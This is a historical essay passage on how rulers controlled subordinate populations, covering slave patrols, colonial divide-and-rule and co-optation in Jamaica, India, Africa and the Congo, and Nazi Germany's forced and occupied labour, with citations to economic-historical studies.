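Passes also had the drawback that worried the Roman senators. Millions of people had to carry the same document, which gave them a common grievance and a simple way to protest together. In March 1960, thousands went to the police station at Sharpeville without their passes and invited arrest. The police opened fire and killed dozens. Parliament did not abolish the controls until 1986.

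### How much the controls mattered

The American laws were much stricter as written than as usually enforced. NCpedia reports that North Carolina's slaveholders allowed more freedom in quiet times and enforced the codes rigorously in times of unrest. The laws were still useful to slaveholders, who needed them most when they feared a revolt. But lax enforcement in quiet times gave people like Gabriel time to organize before anyone was alarmed. Hadden found that wars made white people want closer surveillance but sometimes made the patrols less effective.

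Owners also broke the rules for profit. Some let slaves find their own work in return for a regular payment, and one taught slaves to read and write so they could keep cotton records. An owner with a literate or mobile slave kept all the extra income, while every white person nearby shared the danger. Slaveholders therefore had their own collective action problem, which is probably why the 1740 act set fines for owners who let slaves write or hire themselves out.

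The effect of the literacy laws is even harder to judge. African Americans came out of slavery with extremely little schooling (Collins and Margo 2003, *Historical Perspectives on Racial Differences in Schooling in the United States*), but nobody seems to have measured how much of this was due to the bans. Most owners would not have paid for lessons even without the bans, and many punished reading whether or not it was illegal. Auld told his wife that teaching Douglass was illegal, though Maryland seems never to have had such a law.

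In *A New Perspective on Antebellum Slavery*, Yanochik, Ewing and Thornton (2001) found that slave prices were associated with laws on patrols and laws on owners freeing their slaves. They concluded that such policies helped make slavery secure and profitable.

Patrols might have raised slave prices by reducing escapes. Suppose a slave earned an owner $100 a year and buyers wanted a 10 percent return. Leaving death aside, a slave who could never escape would be worth $1,000. If 2 percent of slaves escaped for good each year, the price would fall to about $833. If patrols halved escapes, it would rise to about $909. But states where slaves were worth more also had more reason to set up patrols, so the association between patrols and prices doesn't prove that patrols raised them.

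Patrols cost slaveholders little. *Enforcement inefficiency* (2025) cites the economist Jeffrey Hummel's estimate, based on the fines in patrol laws, that patrollers' time was worth $4.5 million a year. With nearly four million slaves in 1860, that comes to little more than a dollar per slave.

The number of runaways would not measure how well patrols worked, even if the census figures were reliable. Lawrimore (2024) modeled escape as a response to plantation conditions, the chances of getting away and the options elsewhere, and allowed owners to adjust conditions in reply. An owner who could rely on patrols might provide worse conditions, so patrols could make more people want to run away while also making escape harder.

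These controls did not keep out news from abroad. Julius Scott's *The Common Wind* (2018) traces how news moved among black people in the Caribbean around the time of the Haitian Revolution. Da Cruz notes in a review that Scott pays special attention to sailors, who carried information to people whose rulers tried to restrict it. According to Duke University's *Julius S. Scott* (2020), the book links this shared information to the political events that led to abolition in the British and French Caribbean.

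After the Vesey trials, South Carolina's legislators passed an act to jail free black sailors while their ships were in port. EdSurge's *Laws Against Black Literacy in Pre-Civil War South Still Haunt Education* (2025) places the act among the laws that grew out of white fear of black literacy. News of Haiti could lead enslaved people to believe that a revolt might succeed, but they still had to get past the patrols to learn whether people on the next plantation would join one.

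## Divide and rule and co-optation in colonial rule

Passes and patrols kept people from meeting, but even people who can meet may not act together if they have different things to gain and lose. Colonial governments often made use of this. Divide and rule means keeping subordinate groups from uniting by treating them differently or setting them against each other, as Nazi Germany did when it ranked its foreign workers by nationality. Co-optation gives some of the ruled a stake in the system, as the Spartans may have done with the heads of large helot households and Russian nobles did with village elders. It requires people's active help, which rulers usually have to reward, whereas divide and rule may only require people to stay out of each other's revolts.

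Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, complain that people use that phrase loosely for several different mechanisms. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) model one of these in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, in which a ruler keeps two groups apart by promising a reward that he never has to pay.

### How an unpaid reward can work

Suppose a ruler takes grain from northerners and southerners. Each group grows 100 sacks a year, and he takes 60 of them. If both groups rise against him, they will remove him and keep their whole harvest. If only one does, he will win. A revolt would then unfold like this:

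1. The northerners ask the southerners to join them.
2. The ruler hears of it and makes the southerners an offer. If they stay loyal, he will take nothing from them this year. He will also seize the northerners' whole harvest and give the southerners half of it.
3. The southerners decide whether to join the revolt.

| | Northerners get | Southerners get | Ruler gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes a revolt | 40 | 40 | 120 |
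| The southerners stay loyal | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Both groups revolt | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the southerners care only about this year, they stay loyal, because 150 sacks are better than 100. The northerners can foresee this, so they propose no revolt and live on their 40 sacks. The southerners don't propose one either, because the ruler would make the northerners the same offer. He collects 120 sacks every year and never has to give any away in return for loyalty.

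Divide and rule works less well on people who look further ahead, because they would receive the reward only once but benefit from freedom every year. If the ruler offered the southerners the whole northern harvest, loyalty would bring them 200 + 40 + 40 = 280 sacks over three years. A successful revolt would bring 300, so they would revolt. But if the ruler could add 50 sacks from elsewhere, loyalty would bring 330 and they would stay loyal. Acemoglu and his coauthors expect such rulers to do best when they have outside income, such as foreign aid or mineral wealth, and their opponents are shortsighted. A colonial governor could often get money and troops from home.

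The ruler also has to hear about the revolt in time to make his offer, which is another reason to pay informers. The southerners have to believe he will keep his word. He does in the model, but if Thucydides is right, the Spartans killed 2,000 helots who had trusted them to reward good service.

The two groups in this example need not dislike each other, and a ruler may not gain if they do. Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, describes a model by the political scientist Brenton Kenkel that challenges the idea that a conqueror benefits when his subjects fight among themselves. One reason for doubt is that people who are fighting grow less for him to take.

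### Drivers and maroons in Jamaica

Slaves in eighteenth-century Jamaica outnumbered white people by more than ten to one, and on some large estates by about a hundred to one. The historian Christer Petley, in an essay for the magazine Aeon, argues that the whip alone could not have kept such estates productive year after year. He quotes an estate manager who wrote in 1804 that it was general policy to mix Africans of different nations "so as to balance one set against another". The manager expected two-thirds of the slaves to side with the whites in a revolt.

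Managers also relied on drivers, who were slaves themselves. Drivers made the field gangs work, passed on orders and sometimes negotiated with the white overseers on the gangs' behalf. In return they got more food, better clothes and larger houses, and they tended to live longer than field workers. A few could hope for freedom in an owner's will. One head driver, listed in his estate's records as Emanuel, was also named James Reid because his owner had let an Anglican priest baptize him. Almost everyone else on the list had only one name, which a manager had chosen.

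These privileges were small, but a driver could lose them at any moment and be sent to work in the cane field. Petley describes a watchman in Barbados who lost his post, killed the man who replaced him and then killed himself. A driver therefore had much to lose from a failed revolt, even if he hated slavery as much as anyone.

The colonial government made a more formal bargain with the maroons, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants who lived in Jamaica's mountains. After failing to defeat them in years of war, it signed a treaty in 1739 with Cudjoe, who led the western maroons. Under the terms in A Parcel of Ribbons' *Maroon War Settlement 1739*, Cudjoe's people gained their freedom and 1,500 acres. In return, they had to help suppress any rebels on the island and send back slaves who later ran away. Two white men were to live among them permanently. The eastern maroons signed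 a treaty the following year.

Before the treaty, a slave who reached the mountains might have joined the maroons, but now the maroons could earn ten shillings for handing over a runaway. To make the government's promises believable, the legislators who confirmed the treaty set a fine of £5 for a magistrate who failed to pay the reward and £500 for anyone who seized a maroon as his property. They also freed five slaves who had guided soldiers to maroon settlements. One of them, a woman named Venus, had told a colonel when most of the men would be away.

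Jamaica's maroons helped put down a revolt in 1745 and a much larger one in 1760, when Tacky led more than a thousand slaves. A maroon lieutenant shot Tacky dead. But *After the Treaties* (Sivapragasam 2018), a history based largely on the records of the island's assembly, shows that in 1760 maroons in both the east and the west refused to fight until the government paid them money it already owed. The government did not finish paying for their services in that revolt until the 1780s.

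Jamaica's maroons were less useful against runaways than many historians have supposed. The island had over 300,000 slaves by the early nineteenth century, and planters listed about 1 percent of them as long-term runaways each year. New communities of runaways kept forming in the forests. Sivapragasam thinks poor pay was one reason the maroons did not try harder to catch runaways.

The assembly spent money to keep the peace. In 1770, when a planter proved that he owned the land under one maroon town, it bought 206 acres from him for £412 rather than move the town. But it refused to settle land disputes at Trelawny Town, Cudjoe's old settlement, which led to the Second Maroon War of 1795–96. During that war, maroons helped slaves escape. The government won and deported almost 600 maroons to Nova Scotia, according to Black Agenda Report.

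The treaties seem to have benefited the planters. The number of sugar mills in Jamaica rose from 419 in 1739 to 1,061 half a century later, partly because planters could now settle land that the maroons had made too dangerous. Growing demand for sugar in Britain was among the other causes.

### India before and after 1857

Britain ruled India with relatively few of its own people. Around 1900, India had nearly 300 million inhabitants. The Indian Civil Service, which filled most of the senior posts, had about 1,000 members, nearly all of them British. Indians collected the taxes, staffed the offices and police stations, and made up most of the army.

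The army was the dangerous part of this arrangement. In early 1857 the East India Company, a trading company that governed much of India on Britain's behalf, had roughly 40,000 British soldiers and more than 200,000 Indian ones. Many of the Bengal army's Indian soldiers were high-caste Hindus from the same part of northern India, so they had friends and relatives in other regiments. That spring a rumor spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, contained cow and pig fat, which would have offended both Hindus and Muslims. In May, soldiers at Meerut mutinied and marched to Delhi, where they proclaimed the Mughal emperor, a Muslim, as their leader. Most of the Bengal army's Indian infantry regiments either mutinied or were disarmed before they could.

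The Company's separate armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal during the mutiny. Sikhs and other soldiers from Punjab, along with Gurkhas from Nepal, helped the British retake Delhi in September.

After the rising, the British government took over from the Company and reorganized the army. In 1859 a commission recommended one British soldier for every two Indians in Bengal, and one for every three in Madras and Bombay. The share of Indians in the army fell from more than four-fifths to about two-thirds, and the British kept nearly all the artillery for themselves. Charles Wood, the minister responsible for India, wanted regiments so unlike each other that if one mutinied, the next would be ready to fire on it. Recruiters shifted from the districts that had supplied the mutineers to Punjab and Nepal, whose men they praised as "martial races". By 1914 Punjab had less than a tenth of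 India's people but supplied roughly half of its soldiers.

The British also changed how they treated India's princes after the rising of 1857. Before it, they had taken over several princely states, sometimes because a ruler had died without a son of his own. Most princes nevertheless stayed loyal during the rising, and the governor-general, Lord Canning, compared them to a breakwater in a storm. The British then stopped annexing states and let princes without sons pass their thrones to adopted heirs. The more than 500 princes together ruled about two-fifths of the country's land and a fifth of its people. By giving up the chance to take that land, Britain gained hundreds of local rulers who could expect to lose their thrones if British rule ended.

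### Chiefs in British Africa

British officials were scarce in Africa too. In *The Thin White Line* (1980), the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene counted just over 1,200 administrators in Britain's African colonies in the late 1930s, for about 43 million people. Nigeria had fewer than 400 for some 20 million, or about one for every 50,000. Most colonial soldiers there were African. In 1914 the West African Frontier Force, which garrisoned four colonies, had roughly 7,000 African soldiers under a few hundred British officers and sergeants.

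Colonial administrators relied on indirect rule, governing through local rulers. In northern Nigeria, the British conquered a Muslim empire in 1903 and left most of its emirs in place or replaced them with relatives. The emirs collected taxes, kept part of the money and ran their own courts. A British official advised them, and the governor could remove any emir who disobeyed. Chiefs in many colonies also had to find workers for roads and railways, so some of the resulting anger fell on them instead of the British.

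Co-optation was much harder where there was nobody suitable to co-opt. Many communities in southeastern Nigeria had never had a chief, so the British appointed chiefs and gave them certificates called warrants. Some of these warrant chiefs took bribes and seized property, and their neighbors had no traditional way to restrain them. In 1929, a rumor that the government was about to tax women set off protests by thousands of women, who attacked the chiefs' courts and demanded that the chiefs be removed. Police and soldiers killed about fifty of the women. The government learned that its chiefs could not keep order, and it soon abandoned the warrant system.

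### Rubber in the Congo Free State

The Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. In 1892, as the new pneumatic tire increased demand for rubber, he granted the forests of two river basins in the north to private companies, Abir and Anversoise. He was a majority shareholder in both. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) gives the fullest account of how the companies obtained labor and how their methods affected the region.

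Collecting wild rubber from forest vines required no machines or training, so the companies depended almost entirely on the villagers' labor. One or two European agents ran each collecting post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and set each man a quota of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. Around the town of Baringa, meeting the quota took men about ten days out of every fourteen.

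African sentries enforced the quotas. A new post had 25 to 80 of them, and another 65 to 100 lived in the surrounding villages. The companies recruited them from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence. If a man fell short, the sentries might whip him, kill him or hold his family hostage until he delivered. They had to produce a severed human hand for every bullet they fired, to prove that they had not wasted it.

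The companies jailed, replaced or killed chiefs who did not cooperate. In July 1902 they were holding 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post. In each village a head sentry, called a *kapita*, recruited eight to ten bodyguards and humiliated the established leaders, for example by making them carry rubbish alongside slaves. He often took over their role in settling disputes and took their property. Chiefs also had to answer for the quotas of people who moved away, so they had a reason to stop anyone from leaving.

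This system destroyed much of the workforce it relied on. Men who spent most of their time in the forest couldn't tend their fields, and hungry people died of disease. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died across the Congo between 1880 and 1920. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the true figure could be very different, but the losses were certainly enormous.

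The rubber companies Abir and Anversoise had little reason to preserve the workforce. Their agents earned more if they delivered more rubber, and planters elsewhere were preparing to grow it more cheaply. Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, but by 1905 the vines were nearly exhausted. Both companies left the following year, amid a scandal in Europe over their methods.

To find out whether the damage had lasted, Lowes and Montero compared villages just inside and just outside the concessions. Comparing the concessions with the rest of the country could be misleading, because the companies might have chosen places that were already different. Villages near the border should have been much alike before 1892, because Leopold's officials had drawn the borders around river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior. The borders also didn't follow ethnic or modern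 political boundaries. Lowes and Montero checked the similarity with data on rainfall, soil, disease and earlier customs, and found no important differences at the border.

Household surveys from 2007 and 2014 covered more than 4,000 people within 100 kilometers of the old concessions' border. People just inside the border had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, where the average was about five. They were also about a quarter less wealthy, and their children were shorter for their age. The concessions had lasted only 14 years and had ended a century earlier.

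To find out why the effect had persisted, Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old border where all the residents were migrants or descendants of migrants. They compared people whose families came from inside the concessions with those whose families came from outside. Chiefs in villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. This fits the idea that the companies had replaced leaders who answered to villagers with ones who answered to the companies.

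People from inside the concessions also trusted others more and were more willing to share money. Lowes and Montero suggest that villagers had learned to rely on each other because they couldn't rely on their chiefs. If so, a ruler who co-opts leaders may strengthen the ties among everyone else. This evidence comes from one town and from memories of home villages, so it is weaker than the comparison of schooling and wealth. The study also can't separate the effect of co-opted chiefs from that of the violence, since the same villages suffered both. It may understate the harm, because Leopold's government also ruled the people across the border.

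### How much of this did rulers plan?

Accounts of divide and rule can credit rulers with creating divisions that they only found. The Sikhs of Punjab had their own reasons to fight the Bengal army in 1857, since its soldiers had helped the British conquer them less than ten years before. Nigeria's emirs had ruled their subjects for a century before the British arrived. Even the mixture of nations on Jamaican estates depended a lot on which ships happened to land. Some policies also had other motives. British officers recruited in Punjab partly because it was close to India's northwestern frontier, where they expected a war with Russia.

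The people in the middle also had their own purposes. Sivapragasam objects to treating the maroons simply as collaborators. They had fought for their freedom for decades, and the treaty gave it to them. In 1906 a delegation of Muslim leaders asked the British for separate representation in India's councils out of a real worry that the Hindu majority would outvote them. The British were happy to agree, and critics have called the resulting electorates a classic case of divide and rule.

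These are good reasons to doubt that colonial rulers created most of the divisions they benefited from. But Wood and the Jamaican estate manager wrote down their intentions, and the Congo companies clearly chose outsiders as sentries deliberately. The origin of a division made little difference to the workers, since a slave caught by maroons went back to the plantation whether or not the governor had planned the rivalry between them.

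### What rulers risked by relying on intermediaries

Rulers who use drivers, soldiers or chiefs come to depend on them, and these intermediaries are often better placed than field workers to use that dependence. There are fewer of them, they can usually travel and talk, and some have weapons. The maroons used their position to bargain for their pay. The soldiers of the Bengal army used theirs to begin the most dangerous revolt the British ever faced in India. In the Congo, African soldiers in Leopold's army mutinied in 1895 and 1897 and killed European officers.

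Drivers could turn on their owners as well. Barbados had only one slave rebellion, which began on Easter Sunday 1816, 189 years after the English settled the island. In *The Slave-Drivers' War*, Beckles (1985) named it after its leaders. According to Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions*, the planning covered the whole island and involved drivers, carpenters, domestic slaves and rangers, the workers whom masters trusted most. One of them was Bussa, the head ranger on his plantation. Masters had given these workers authority over other slaves and more freedom to move around, both useful for organizing a revolt. The rebellion failed, but it shows that privileges did not reliably secure loyalty.

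Colonial governments also needed clerks, teachers and lawyers, and the schools that trained them produced many leaders of independence movements. Mohandas Gandhi and Jawaharlal Nehru both qualified as lawyers in London. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, African veterans of the British army marched in 1948 to demand the pensions and jobs they had been promised. Police killed three of them, and the riots that followed helped turn a cautious campaign for self-government into a mass movement.

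Most intermediaries never rebelled, and some had made themselves dependent on their rulers. When Britain left India in 1947, it ended its treaties with the princes and told them to come to terms with India or Pakistan. Within a few years, nearly all the princes had lost their power.

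## Nazi Germany's foreign and occupied labor

Nazi Germany conquered most of Europe in about three years and needed the workers of the countries it occupied almost at once, while colonial governments often had decades to find local allies. The economic historian Hein Klemann reports in CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* that Germany's own civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944, as the army took more men. Foreigners replaced about three-quarters of the lost workers.

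In the late summer of 1944, German records listed 7.6 million foreign workers, 5.7 million of them civilians and 1.9 million prisoners of war. Ulrich Herbert's *The Army of Millions of the Modern Slave State* (1999) puts them at about 23 percent of all employed workers. The National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe* gives one-fifth, perhaps because it counts more kinds of German worker. Foreign workers made up close to half of the workforce in farming and more than 40 or 50 percent in arms firms such as Daimler-Benz and Volkswagen, with 70 or 80 percent in some workshops.

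Over the whole war, 13.5 million foreign civilians, prisoners of war and camp inmates worked in Germany, according to a rough estimate in Spoerer's *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime* (2002). He thinks 80 to 90 percent of them were forced laborers and about 2.5 million died.

Recruiters first offered western Europeans German wages, but few accepted. *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (Spoerer 2010) describes how the occupation authorities then closed local factories and cut the food rations of families whose members had not registered for work. When this also failed, they drafted whole age groups. In Poland and the Soviet Union, police surrounded villages and cinemas and took anyone who could not prove they had a job. German leaders could have drafted more German women instead, but were reluctant for ideological and social reasons, so their dependence on foreigners was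 partly a choice.

### Soviet prisoners of war

Germany's need for workers did not protect Soviet prisoners of war. Germany was already short of workers when it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but its army let about 2 million of its 3.35 million Soviet prisoners starve to death in the first months of the campaign. A year earlier, the army had moved more than 2 million French and Belgian prisoners to Germany without difficulty.

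German leaders had expected to win quickly and bring their soldiers back to the factories. They also despised Slavs and did not want more of them in Germany. In late October 1941, when the advance had stalled, Hitler decided to use Soviet prisoners as workers in Germany. By then many were dead or too weak to work, and large numbers kept dying through the winter. Germany's need for labor could not protect the prisoners until its leaders recognized that need and supplied enough food.

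The government also brought in Soviet civilians. In 1942 and 1943 their rations were often so small that a few weeks after arriving they could no longer work, and many firms complained that employing them was unprofitable. Spoerer estimates that about 90 percent of these civilians survived, not counting those sent to concentration camps. But their death rate was six times that of German workers of the same age.

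The contrast with the prisoners of 1941, about 60 percent of whom died, suggests that wanting people's work led the Germans to keep more of them alive. But the comparison is imperfect, because many of the soldiers were already exhausted when they surrendered, while most of the civilians were young and had come from their homes.

### The murder of Jewish workers

By the summer of 1941, about 50,000 Jews were working for arms firms in Germany. Their jobs delayed their deportation but did not prevent it. Officials argued that there were enough Poles and Ukrainians to replace them, and Herbert considers this the most important reason for the final decision to deport them. By the summer of 1943, hardly any Jews were left in Germany.

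In occupied Poland, the army tried to keep its Jewish workers for longer. In July 1942 Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, which ran the concentration camps, ordered the murder of all Polish Jews by the end of the year. In September General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in central Poland, wrote that 300,000 of the region's roughly one million industrial workers were Jews, including 100,000 skilled workers. He asked Himmler only to carry out the killing without harming essential war work. Gienanth lost his command within weeks. Himmler agreed to keep some workers in camps under SS control, but wrote that they too would disappear one day.

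Fear of resistance could also outweigh the need for labor. After prisoners revolted at the Treblinka and Sobibor death camps in 1943, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish workers around Lublin in two days that November.

In 1944 the labor shortage finally led the SS to begin sending Jewish prisoners to work in Germany. That spring it deported hundreds of thousands of Jews from Hungary to Auschwitz. Herbert reports that the SS gassed about 350,000 of them immediately and chose about 100,000 for work because they looked strong. Even then, the need for workers did not save most children and old people.

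A ruler's need for workers protects them only if he has no aim that he values more than their work. The Nazi leadership valued killing Jews more than their labor. It postponed killing Jewish workers when it thought the war effort required the delay, and had them killed when it thought it could replace them or began to fear them.

The best evidence against racism as the main explanation for Germany's treatment of occupied peoples comes from Czechoslovakia. Nazi doctrine ranked Czechs low because they were Slavs, but Germany needed Czech coal, steel and machinery, and official rations in the Czech lands were higher than elsewhere in occupied Europe. Klemann puts deaths among Czechoslovakia's non-Jewish civilians at 0.4 percent of the population, against 6.7 percent in Poland, the Baltic countries and the occupied Soviet Union. He concludes that productivity and distance from the fighting mattered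 more than Nazi racism. This seems right for non-Jewish Czechs. But Czechoslovakia's Jews, a small minority, suffered 277,000 deaths, more than four times as many as all its other civilians.

### Which prisoners employers could replace

From September 1942 the SS hired out concentration camp prisoners to private industry on a large scale. A firm paid 4 marks a day for an unskilled prisoner and 6 for a skilled one, roughly half what a German worker cost. Most of the money went to the German treasury.

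Under this arrangement, hardly anyone lost money when a prisoner died. Unlike a slave owner, a firm could ask the SS for a replacement instead of buying one. The chemical company I.G. Farben did this at Monowitz, its building site near Auschwitz. The SS agreed that no more than 5 percent of the prisoners could be out sick at a time, and that the company would stop paying for anyone who was sick for more than 21 days. The SS sent sick prisoners back to Auschwitz and replaced them. Of about 35,000 prisoners who worked for the company there, between 23,000 and 30,000 died.

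Prisoners who worked at machines had a better chance of surviving, partly because their employers had to train them. If training took three weeks and prisoners survived for only three months, the firm would spend nearly a quarter of the time it paid for on training. On a building site, a new prisoner could start carrying cement the next morning. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the more likely the prisoner was to survive. A few employers, including Oskar Schindler, saved Jewish workers by telling the SS that the workers were hard to replace.

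Machine workers differed in more than skill. They also worked indoors, out of the rain and cold, and were usually women, whom guards tended to harass less than they harassed men. But the evidence supports Emerson's point about substitutes. Although Germany desperately needed labor in 1944, a particular man digging a tunnel could be worth almost nothing to the people who controlled him if he was easy to replace.

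### Badges, camps and punishment

The system for controlling foreigners began with the Poles. Under decrees of March 1940, Poles had to wear a "P" on their clothing and, where possible, live in camps. They could not use swimming pools, ride express trains or go to church with Germans, and a Polish man who had sex with a German woman faced public execution. Soviet civilians later had to wear a badge reading "OST" ("east"). The badges let shopkeepers turn the wearers away and made it harder for sympathetic Germans to spend time with them.

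There may have been 30,000 camps. Herbert estimates that 400,000 to 500,000 Germans had some part in running the system, or about one for every 15 to 19 foreigners. Barbed wire and guards surrounded the first camps for Soviet civilians, but within months the authorities decided they didn't need to guard them directly. A runaway's home was either under German occupation or across the front. Many who did escape were only trying to find a better job in Germany.

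Foreigners' treatment depended mainly on their nationality:

| Group | Pay | Food and housing |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europeans and citizens of allied countries | In principle, the same as Germans | German rations for similar work; mostly in unguarded camps |
| Poles | German wages, less a special 15 percent tax and other deductions | Less food and of worse quality, though farm workers often ate better |
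| Soviet civilians | Officially about 40 percent of German wages; some firms paid nothing | Constant hunger for those in industry; in guarded camps at first |
| Concentration camp prisoners | Nothing at first, later tokens for the camp canteen | Very little food; SS guards |

The ranking of foreign workers came from Nazi racial doctrine, but it also helped the Germans control them by dividing them. A French machinist on German wages had little reason to risk his pay by helping a hungry Ukrainian at the next bench. People in the same camp also turned on each other because of hunger, and Spoerer reports that theft and betrayal were endemic.

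German workers also gained from the system. In workshops where most workers were foreign, the Germans mainly trained and supervised them. A man who had been an ordinary worker under a foreman in 1939 might be supervising twenty foreigners by 1943, which gave him a stake in the system whatever he thought of the government.

The Gestapo, or secret police, set up "work education camps" for foreigners who broke the rules. Conditions were about as bad as in a concentration camp, but prisoners usually stayed for three to eight weeks and then went back to the same employer. Firms helped to develop these camps and preferred them to concentration camps, because the SS rarely gave workers back. Employers also expected the sight of injured workers returning to frighten the others.

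### Output and sabotage

Employers got much more work out of people they fed properly. French prisoners of war, who had adequate food, rest and training, soon produced almost as much as Germans. By 1944 officials knew that better food and pay could raise output by more than they cost, and improved the official terms for Soviet workers. Few of these workers remembered any improvement when historians interviewed them. They did not know the new rules and had nobody to complain to, so managers and corrupt kitchen staff could ignore the changes.

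In 1943, I.G. Farben tried rewarding prisoners at Monowitz who worked harder with tokens. Prisoners could spend these on things like toothpowder or in the camp brothel, but not on food, and output did not rise as the company had hoped. Late in 1944, shortly before the Soviet army arrived, chemical firms in the region decided to tie food to output instead, which would have kept stronger prisoners alive at the expense of weaker ones.

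A former official in charge of foreigners at the security police's head office later estimated that foreigners had committed about 6,800 acts of sabotage a year, fewer than one for every thousand of the more than 7 million foreigners in the country. His office, which was usually quick to suspect conspiracies, attributed almost all of these acts to personal motives.

The true number of sabotage cases must have been higher, because the best sabotage looks like an accident or bad workmanship. At Mittelbau-Dora, an underground factory, prisoners formed an international resistance group and sabotaged the V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets they were building. Many of these weapons missed their targets, but nobody knows how many failed because of sabotage, since both were new and unreliable. The factory still produced thousands of rockets.

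### Running occupied countries

Germany obtained far more labor by leaving people at home and buying what they made. This required few Germans. In 1941 fewer than a hundred German officials supervised Denmark, a country of nearly 4 million people, because the Danish government stayed in office. Dutch civil servants kept working under German commissioners, and in France the Vichy government administered the country on German terms.

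After its defeat in 1940, France had to pay 400 million francs a day for the cost of the occupation, which was much more than the troops really cost. Oosterlinck (2023) notes that the charge fell to 300 million in May 1941 and rose to 500 million after German forces took over the rest of France. The payments worked like this:

1. The Bank of France credits a German account with newly created francs.
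2. German buyers use the francs to order, say, trucks from a French company.
3. The company pays its workers and suppliers and keeps the profit.
4. The French government tries to borrow the new francs back by selling bonds, so that prices don't rise too fast.

When a French company sold trucks to the Germans, France lost the trucks, but the company gained, and so did its workers if they would otherwise have been unemployed. This is Olson's problem again, since each firm had a good reason to sell even though the country grew poorer as all of them did so. Oosterlinck quotes the French writer Arnoult's remark that the Germans always bought everything correctly, but with money they had stolen from the French.

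France's annual payments to Germany ranged from 19.5 to 55.5 percent of French national output. In 1943 they were about twice the rest of the French government's spending. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008), in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, used a model of the French economy to estimate the effect on ordinary people. Even their lowest estimates imply a severe cut in consumption, and the loss of workers to Germany and lower real wages made it worse. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), they think the payments were probably about as much as a conqueror can take while leaving a state intact.

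### Does conquest pay?

After studying several twentieth-century occupations, the political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. He was disputing an old argument that industrial countries are not worth conquering because their people are too patriotic and well organized to work for an invader.

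Industrial life may even help the invader. A peasant family can live for a while on what it grows, but people in a city need wages, ration cards, coal and electricity, and an occupier who controls these can punish a whole district without entering any houses. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review in Times Higher Education, pointed out that Liberman uses "pay" to mean only that invaders can use the economies they seize. This doesn't show that Germany gained more from its conquests than it lost in the war.

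Klemann's figures support Liberman in one way. Western Europe, where the Germans mostly left firms running, contributed about 1,170 marks per person to the German war effort, compared with about 90 marks from Eastern Europe, where they plundered and destroyed. Before the war, the west was only a little more than twice as rich per person, so wealth can't explain the whole difference, though heavy fighting in the east must explain some of it.

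But the Germans could have taken more. Estimates of the share of Germany's war costs that occupied Europe covered range from the historian Adam Tooze's 25 percent to Götz Aly's 70 percent. Klemann arrives at 28.6 percent, including loot and forced labor. In 1938 the economies that Germany later occupied were together about twice the size of its own. Western Europe alone would have covered around 40 percent of those costs if the Germans had exploited it as heavily as their own country.

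Klemann says sabotage did not cause this shortfall. France, which contributed much less per person than the Netherlands or Norway, ran short of coal and raw materials because Nazi leaders preferred to keep them for Germany. Some of these leaders, disappointed with French deliveries, pressed for more labor roundups. In western Europe, two people went into hiding for every one the Germans took, so the roundups reduced local production more than they increased Germany's. The millions of people who refused to go to Germany therefore had an effect, mostly by hiding individually rather than by striking together.

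### Amsterdam, the Dutch countryside and Copenhagen

People in occupied countries also tried open strikes. In mid-February 1941, Amsterdam shipyard workers walked out over a plan to send some of them to work in Germany, and the authorities dropped the plan. A week later, German police seized more than 400 young Jewish men in the city. The banned Communist Party called a general strike, and on February 25 the tram drivers stayed away from work. News of the strike spread as people saw that the trams weren't running. As many as 300,000 people joined in and around the city.

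The strikers wanted the Germans to stop persecuting Jews, and many also feared forced labor in Germany. Police and SS troops fired on crowds and killed nine people, and the strike was over by February 27. The Germans fined Amsterdam 15 million guilders and shot three of the strikers in March. Nearly all the Jewish men they deported died in the camps.

A larger strike began on April 29, 1943, when the German commander in the Netherlands ordered some 300,000 former Dutch soldiers to report as prisoners of war so that he could send them to work in Germany. Workers at the Stork machine factory in Hengelo stopped within hours, and a telephone operator there called other firms to tell them. Hundreds of thousands of people struck, and farmers refused to deliver milk or poured it away. The Germans declared martial law, executed about 80 people and shot dead roughly as many more in the streets. The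 strike was broken in about a week. The Germans never formally withdrew the order, but they exempted many of the men and others hid, so only about 10,000 of the 300,000 became prisoners.

Strikers in Copenhagen won a clearer concession. In June 1944, after a wave of sabotage, the German authorities imposed an 8 p.m. curfew. Shipyard workers went home at midday, saying they had to tend their vegetable gardens before dark. The Germans moved the curfew to 11 p.m. but then executed eight members of a resistance group, and by June 30 the whole city was on strike. The strikers demanded an end to the curfew and the removal of the Schalburg Corps, a hated force of Danish Nazis. The Germans surrounded Copenhagen and cut off its water, gas and electricity. About a hundred people died during the strike. After several days the Germans restored the supplies, lifted the curfew and took the Corps off the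 streets, and the strikers went back to work.

Denmark supplied Germany with a lot of meat and butter, and the Germans had few troops to spare a month after the Allied landings in Normandy. Ending a curfew was also a small concession, far smaller than giving up the murder of Jews or the supply of foreign labor would have been. In September the Germans arrested the Danish police and deported about 2,000 of them to concentration camps.

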